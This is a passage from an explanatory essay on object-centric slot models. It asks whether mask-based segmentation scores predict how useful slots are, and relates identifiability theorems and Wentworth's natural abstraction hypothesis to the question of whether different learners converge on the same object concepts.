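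They also question whether object-centric learning has to be unsupervised. Researchers sometimes justify this requirement by comparison with infants, but infants also use motion and depth to tell objects apart. A system built for practical use has no reason to ignore available labels. But a segmenter trained on labelled outlines can't show whether a network can discover objects by itself, however good its masks are.

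Rubinstein and colleagues also defend the current benchmarks. In synthetic scenes, researchers know the variables that generated each image, such as every object's position and colour, and can check directly whether each slot encodes one object. They don't have these variables for photographs, so they either predict a few labelled properties from the slots or decode each slot to see whether it shows only one object. Mask scores quantify the second check. Didolkar and colleagues similarly defend FG-ARI as a measure of how well a model splits a scene into objects, and treat the content of the slots as a separate question.

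This is a good reason to keep measuring masks, and scoring them also takes little compute because it doesn't require training a downstream model. But it doesn't justify ranking models' usefulness by their mask scores, since the outline model would pass the decoding test perfectly.

Replacing mask scores with another proxy for usefulness would not remove the risk of being misled. Rubinstein and colleagues measured how well their two selection methods distinguish foreground from background in ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the methods scored almost equally, at 90.1% and 89.6% (area under the ROC curve, where chance is 50%). But on Waterbirds, with the same HQES masks, worst-group accuracy was 96.0% with one method and 86.8% with the other.

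## What the results say about learners converging on the same abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is partly a claim about how alike different learners are, but segmentation and usefulness scores compare a model with outlines or a task that people chose, not with another model. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His motivation was that, if the hypothesis is true, it should be much easier to specify human concepts to an AI system.

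### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. A gear has a huge number of atoms, but you only need its rotation angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.

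| Claim | Test that Wentworth proposes | Nearest measurement on slot models |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | simulate a system in detail and check whether a short summary covers what matters at a distance | usefulness of the slots |
| Human-compatibility | check whether people recognise the summary as a familiar concept | segmentation score |
| Convergence | train varied learners in a world with known abstractions and see what they learn | agreement between the slots of different models |

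The last column is an inference, because nobody designed the segmentation and usefulness studies to test this hypothesis.

Segmentation scores are a poor measure of convergence unless they are close to perfect. Suppose two models each see a cube and a ball of 100 pixels each, and each model cuts both objects in half. Each model has an FG-ARI of 0.50, whichever direction it cuts. If both cut vertically along the same lines, their masks are identical and the ARI between them is 1. If one cuts vertically and the other horizontally, the ARI between their masks is 0.32.

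### What makes a summary natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be separate parts of the world, such as patches of an image. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions:

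$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Mediation means once you know $\Lambda$, knowing one part doesn't help you predict the others. Redundancy means you can work out $\Lambda$ from any single part, with at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty left.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion post, uses the example of a wooden chair. All the chair's pieces move together, so anyone who knows its geometry can infer its position and orientation from any one piece. Given them, the remaining small vibrations of the pieces are roughly independent. The chair's position and orientation are therefore a natural latent over its pieces.

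For a simpler case, suppose two patches of a cube both show its colour, which is one of eight equally common colours, and each patch has its own random surface grain. The colour is a natural latent containing three bits. The first patch's grain isn't a natural latent, because the second patch doesn't reveal it. A summary that leaves out the colour fails mediation, because it doesn't account for the patches' matching colours.

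Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. A variable that accounts for all the dependence between two parts must contain whatever both parts reveal. So if one learner has a natural latent, and a second learner's latent accounts for all the dependence between the same parts, the first latent can be computed from the second. The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. For example, if either patch alone reveals the colour to within 0.05 bits, any latent that mediates exactly between the patches determines the colour to within 0.1 bits.

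They also show that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second learner could use the whole first patch as its latent, or the whole second patch, since either one trivially mediates. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, the first learner's latent must be recoverable from each patch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds only if both learners make the same predictions about the observations and agree on how to divide them into parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. Three flips of a biased coin have none because one flip gives too little information about the bias, but two batches of 500 flips do have one. Similarly, an object's properties might be natural latents over large patches but not over small ones.

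These conditions help explain why better masks don't always make slots more useful, though applying them to slots is an inference. A slot with a perfect mask but no colour information fails mediation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another learner's concept of colour can be recovered from it. Splitting an object between two slots need not lose information that both halves reveal, which fits the finding that extra slots lowered FG-ARI a lot but barely affected answers to questions. However, one half doesn't show the object's full shape. In the companion post, a chair's geometry is natural over time because the whole chair is there at every moment. Video therefore gives a learner evidence about shape that a single image lacks.

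### What a strong or weak link would mean

If slots that matched human objects were reliably more useful across many unrelated tasks, that would support both abstractability and human-compatibility, because it would suggest that the objects people recognise capture much of what matters elsewhere. It would support convergence only indirectly, by giving varied learners a reason to find the same objects. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that a system with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related.

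The actual results support a weaker conclusion. Models that failed to separate objects did worse at property prediction and planning, but among models that separated them reasonably well, mask quality poorly predicted question-answering performance. Even the strong correlation between mask quality and property prediction is limited evidence for abstractability, because the properties are the variables the designer used to create the scene. Predicting them doesn't show that they matter for anything else.

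A weak link wouldn't refute the hypothesis either. The relevant summary is the slot's content, which the mask may measure badly. The task may also need a different level of detail. In the comments on his post, Wentworth says different minds need not use all the same abstractions. People on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow, while others may distinguish many kinds of it. A model that puts a chair's back and seat in separate slots could be using abstractions just as natural as the whole chair.

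But if these explanations can account for any result, the studies can't test the hypothesis. Wentworth's replies contain a more testable claim, that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. Two people may have coarser or finer concepts of snow, but they shouldn't have concepts that differ only slightly. The companion post compares this to clustering algorithms, which tend to settle on one of a few solutions. Slot Attention works much like a clustering algorithm, which suggests a test. Different training runs should either keep chairs whole or divide them into backs, seats and legs, but shouldn't cut them along a new arbitrary line each time. Ordinary segmentation scores don't distinguish these outcomes.

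One commenter on the post distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis". Experiments on usefulness test only the weaker one, because several ways of dividing a scene could be equally useful. Another commenter doubts uniqueness because concepts depend on tasks and tools. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track a journey by imagining a reference island moving against the stars. They have great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that Western sailors use, and Western anthropologists had similar difficulty understanding the navigators' method.

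### The limits of synthetic scenes

Most of the strong correlations between segmentation and usefulness come from synthetic images, which are a poor test of natural abstractions. A programmer chose the objects in these images, such as cubes and balls, and wrote a program that draws them from a short list of properties. This guarantees that a short summary of each image exists, and a model that finds it has recovered the programmer's concepts. It is still an open question whether the physical world has equally compact summaries.

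The companion post bases concepts such as "dog" on features that occur together, which is why you can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome. The images in these datasets also lack such clusters, because their properties are mostly independent, as they are when every shape comes equally often in every colour and size. The images can test whether a model separates individual objects, but not whether it discovers natural kinds of object.

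Slot models are also partly designed to produce the expected result, because their slots compete for regions, share one network and, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, usually match the true objects in number. If several slot models find the same objects, their shared design may be the reason. A simple classifier trained on labelled masks found object grouping in DINOv2 features. This is better evidence of convergence, because nothing in DINOv2's architecture requires one vector per object.

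### When learners must recover the same objects

Other researchers have studied when success is mathematically guaranteed. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, assume that a hidden vector $z_k$ describes each object and a renderer $f$ turns all the vectors into an image, $x = f(z_1, \dots, z_K)$. The renderer must have two properties.

The first is compositionality, which means that each pixel depends on at most one object. The second is irreducibility, which means that an object's pixels can't be divided into two groups with separate information. The formal version uses the Jacobian $J$, a table of how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each hidden number. For every division of an object's pixels into groups $S_1$ and $S_2$,

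$$\text{rank}(J_{S_1 \cup S_2}) < \text{rank}(J_{S_1}) + \text{rank}(J_{S_2})$$

If one hidden number determines the brightness of two pixels, each pixel has rank 1 and the pair also has rank 1, so under the definition they are part of the same object. If each pixel has its own hidden number, the pair has rank 2, and the pixels are separate objects.

Brady and colleagues prove that if a learner's encoder is smooth and loses no information, and its decoder is also compositional, then each of its slots contains all the information about exactly one object and none about the others. They call this slot identifiability. The slots may come in a different order and use a different code, so a learned slot equals $h_k(z_k)$ for some invertible function $h_k$.

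Convergence follows in one further step, which is an inference here. If learners A and B both meet the conditions, then for any object $k$

$$\hat z^B = h^B_k\bigl((h^A_k)^{-1}(\hat z^A)\bigr)$$

Undoing learner A's code and then applying learner B's converts A's slot into B's. The theorem requires no assumption about which objects tend to appear together, but most of the synthetic datasets build one in. Brady and colleagues deliberately avoided defining objects statistically, because a coffee cup makes a table more likely to be in the picture even though the two are separate objects.

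To measure how far a real model achieves this, they devised the slot identifiability score. They train nonlinear models to predict each true object's description from each slot, match slots to objects, and take the $R^2$ of the matched pairs. They then subtract the highest $R^2$ the same slot achieves for any other object. A slot that predicts its own object with an $R^2$ of 0.95 and a neighbour with 0.30 would score 0.65. Unlike a mask score, this score penalises a slot that contains information about the wrong object.

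Brady and colleagues first tested the theory with 180 small models on artificial, non-image data. As predicted, the models that reconstructed the data well and had nearly compositional decoders also had high identifiability scores. They then trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four flat shapes. Scores again tended to rise as reconstruction and compositionality improved. But slots also contained some information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. If so, a model can produce accurate masks even when its slots mix information about different objects.

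### New combinations of objects

Brady and colleagues assume that training covers every possible combination of objects. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, relax this. Their learner must see each object in all its possible states but only some of the combinations. For the slots to remain correct on the others, they require two more conditions. The decoder must be additive, so that it draws each slot separately and sums the pictures:

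$$\hat f(\hat z) = \sum_k \varphi_k(\hat z_k)$$

The encoder must also correctly read whatever the decoder draws, including new combinations. To train this encoder-decoder consistency, Wiedemer and colleagues mix slots from two images into a new set $z'$, draw the result, encode the drawing and penalise any difference from the original slots:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z')) - z' \bigr\rVert^2$$

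Here $\hat g$ is the encoder. Standard Slot Attention isn't additive, because the softmax over its masks lets a change in one slot alter how the decoder renders another. Wiedemer and colleagues modified it step by step and tested each version on images of two shapes that never overlap. The table gives $R^2$ on unseen combinations. On familiar ones, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

| Version of Slot Attention | Object properties from slots | Reconstruction |
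|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With additive decoder and consistency training | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone made a difference well within the reported uncertainty, so most of the improvement in the slots came after consistency training. The standard model's results also suggest that two learners could agree almost perfectly on familiar scenes and still disagree about new ones, so a comparison between them should include both kinds of scene.

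### Assumptions that real models break

Real images break compositionality wherever a pixel depends on more than one object, as with reflections, translucent materials and the edges of objects that hide others. Brady and colleagues acknowledge these cases. Their theorem also requires the slots to contain exactly as many numbers as the true description. In their image experiment, the slots had 64 numbers in total, although four shapes with five properties each need only 20. Models for photographs use much larger slots. Spare capacity allows information about other objects to leak into a slot.

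Newer models also depart from the theory in ways that Brady and colleagues did not test. A transformer decoder, as in SLATE, can use every slot for every part of the image, so nothing in its design makes it compositional or additive. DINOSAUR's slots can lose details such as colour, which makes the encoder non-invertible. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that two such models will find the same objects, but the models still might, because the conditions are sufficient and nobody has proved them necessary.

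Training a model to satisfy the conditions directly takes a lot of memory. In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) report that penalising violations of compositionality takes at least 125 gigabytes of GPU memory for a network of only 500,000 parameters. They instead make an assumption about the slots, modelling each image's slots as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. They combine these mixtures over the dataset and prove that the slots are identifiable without an additive decoder. The remaining ambiguity is the order of the slots and an affine transformation, meaning a linear change of code plus a shift.

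Theorists have also begun to study what happens when the assumed structure is wrong. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) gives conditions for approximately recovering groups of hidden variables in that case. Its experiments use artificial data, and it leaves the approximate recovery of individual variables to future work.

### The missing test

A direct test of convergence would measure how closely slots agree between models, then relate that agreement to the slots' usefulness. No published study appears to have done this. Kori and colleagues come closest to the first step, reporting that the overall distribution of their slots is stable across training runs. They used this stability to support their theorem and did not test whether runs that agree more also produce more useful slots.

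Dittadi and colleagues already trained 40 models on each dataset, which gives 780 pairs, 600 of them between different architectures. For each pair, a researcher could match the slots by mask overlap, train a small network to predict one model's slots from the other's, and measure the $R^2$ on new images. Subtracting how well each slot predicts slots it wasn't matched with would give a version of the slot identifiability score that uses a second model in place of the true objects, so the score would need no labels. The researcher could then check whether the models that agree most with others are also the most useful, both within each architecture and across all of them.

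*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) is a close precedent that uses models without slots. It covers variational autoencoders meant to be disentangled, with each number in the representation describing one property, such as size. Duan and colleagues expected successful runs to resemble one another and unsuccessful ones to be tangled in different ways, so they scored each model by how well its numbers matched those of other runs with the same settings, ignoring order and sign. Across 5,400 models, this score worked about as well as existing measures that need labels. The ranking also correlated well with performance on a fair classification task and a reinforcement learning task.

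This result makes the test on slots look worthwhile, but it isn't strong evidence for natural abstractions. Duan and colleagues mainly compared runs of the same design, and they warn that their starting assumption may not hold for other kinds of model. They also note that colour can be described equally well by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. If every run picks the same description, the training method may be the reason. Even similar models don't automatically agree. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that the random seed and the strength of regularisation strongly affected disentanglement scores, while the training objective seemed to matter less.

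Slot models would need additional controls. Two models built on the same frozen DINOv2 encoder might agree because they receive the same features. Models that assign each slot to a fixed quarter of the image would agree perfectly without finding any objects. Agreement between different architectures with different encoders would therefore be stronger evidence that learners converge on the same abstractions.

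The measure of agreement also needs checking, because correlations between the true variables can raise it. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines the mean correlation coefficient, a common score for how well learned variables match true ones. In one of its examples, a model recovers one of three variables perfectly but mixes the other two, adding half of each to the other. With the same mixing, the score is 0.93 when the true variables are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Slots could likewise seem to agree more on photographs than on synthetic scenes only because the properties of real objects are correlated.

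These readings of the possible outcomes are again inferences. If slots that agreed across architectures were also more useful on many tasks, that would be good evidence that learners converge on useful abstractions. High agreement with no relation to usefulness would suggest that the models mainly share a design bias. If models were equally useful but disagreed even at the same level of detail, that would count against the unique abstraction hypothesis but not against the weaker one.
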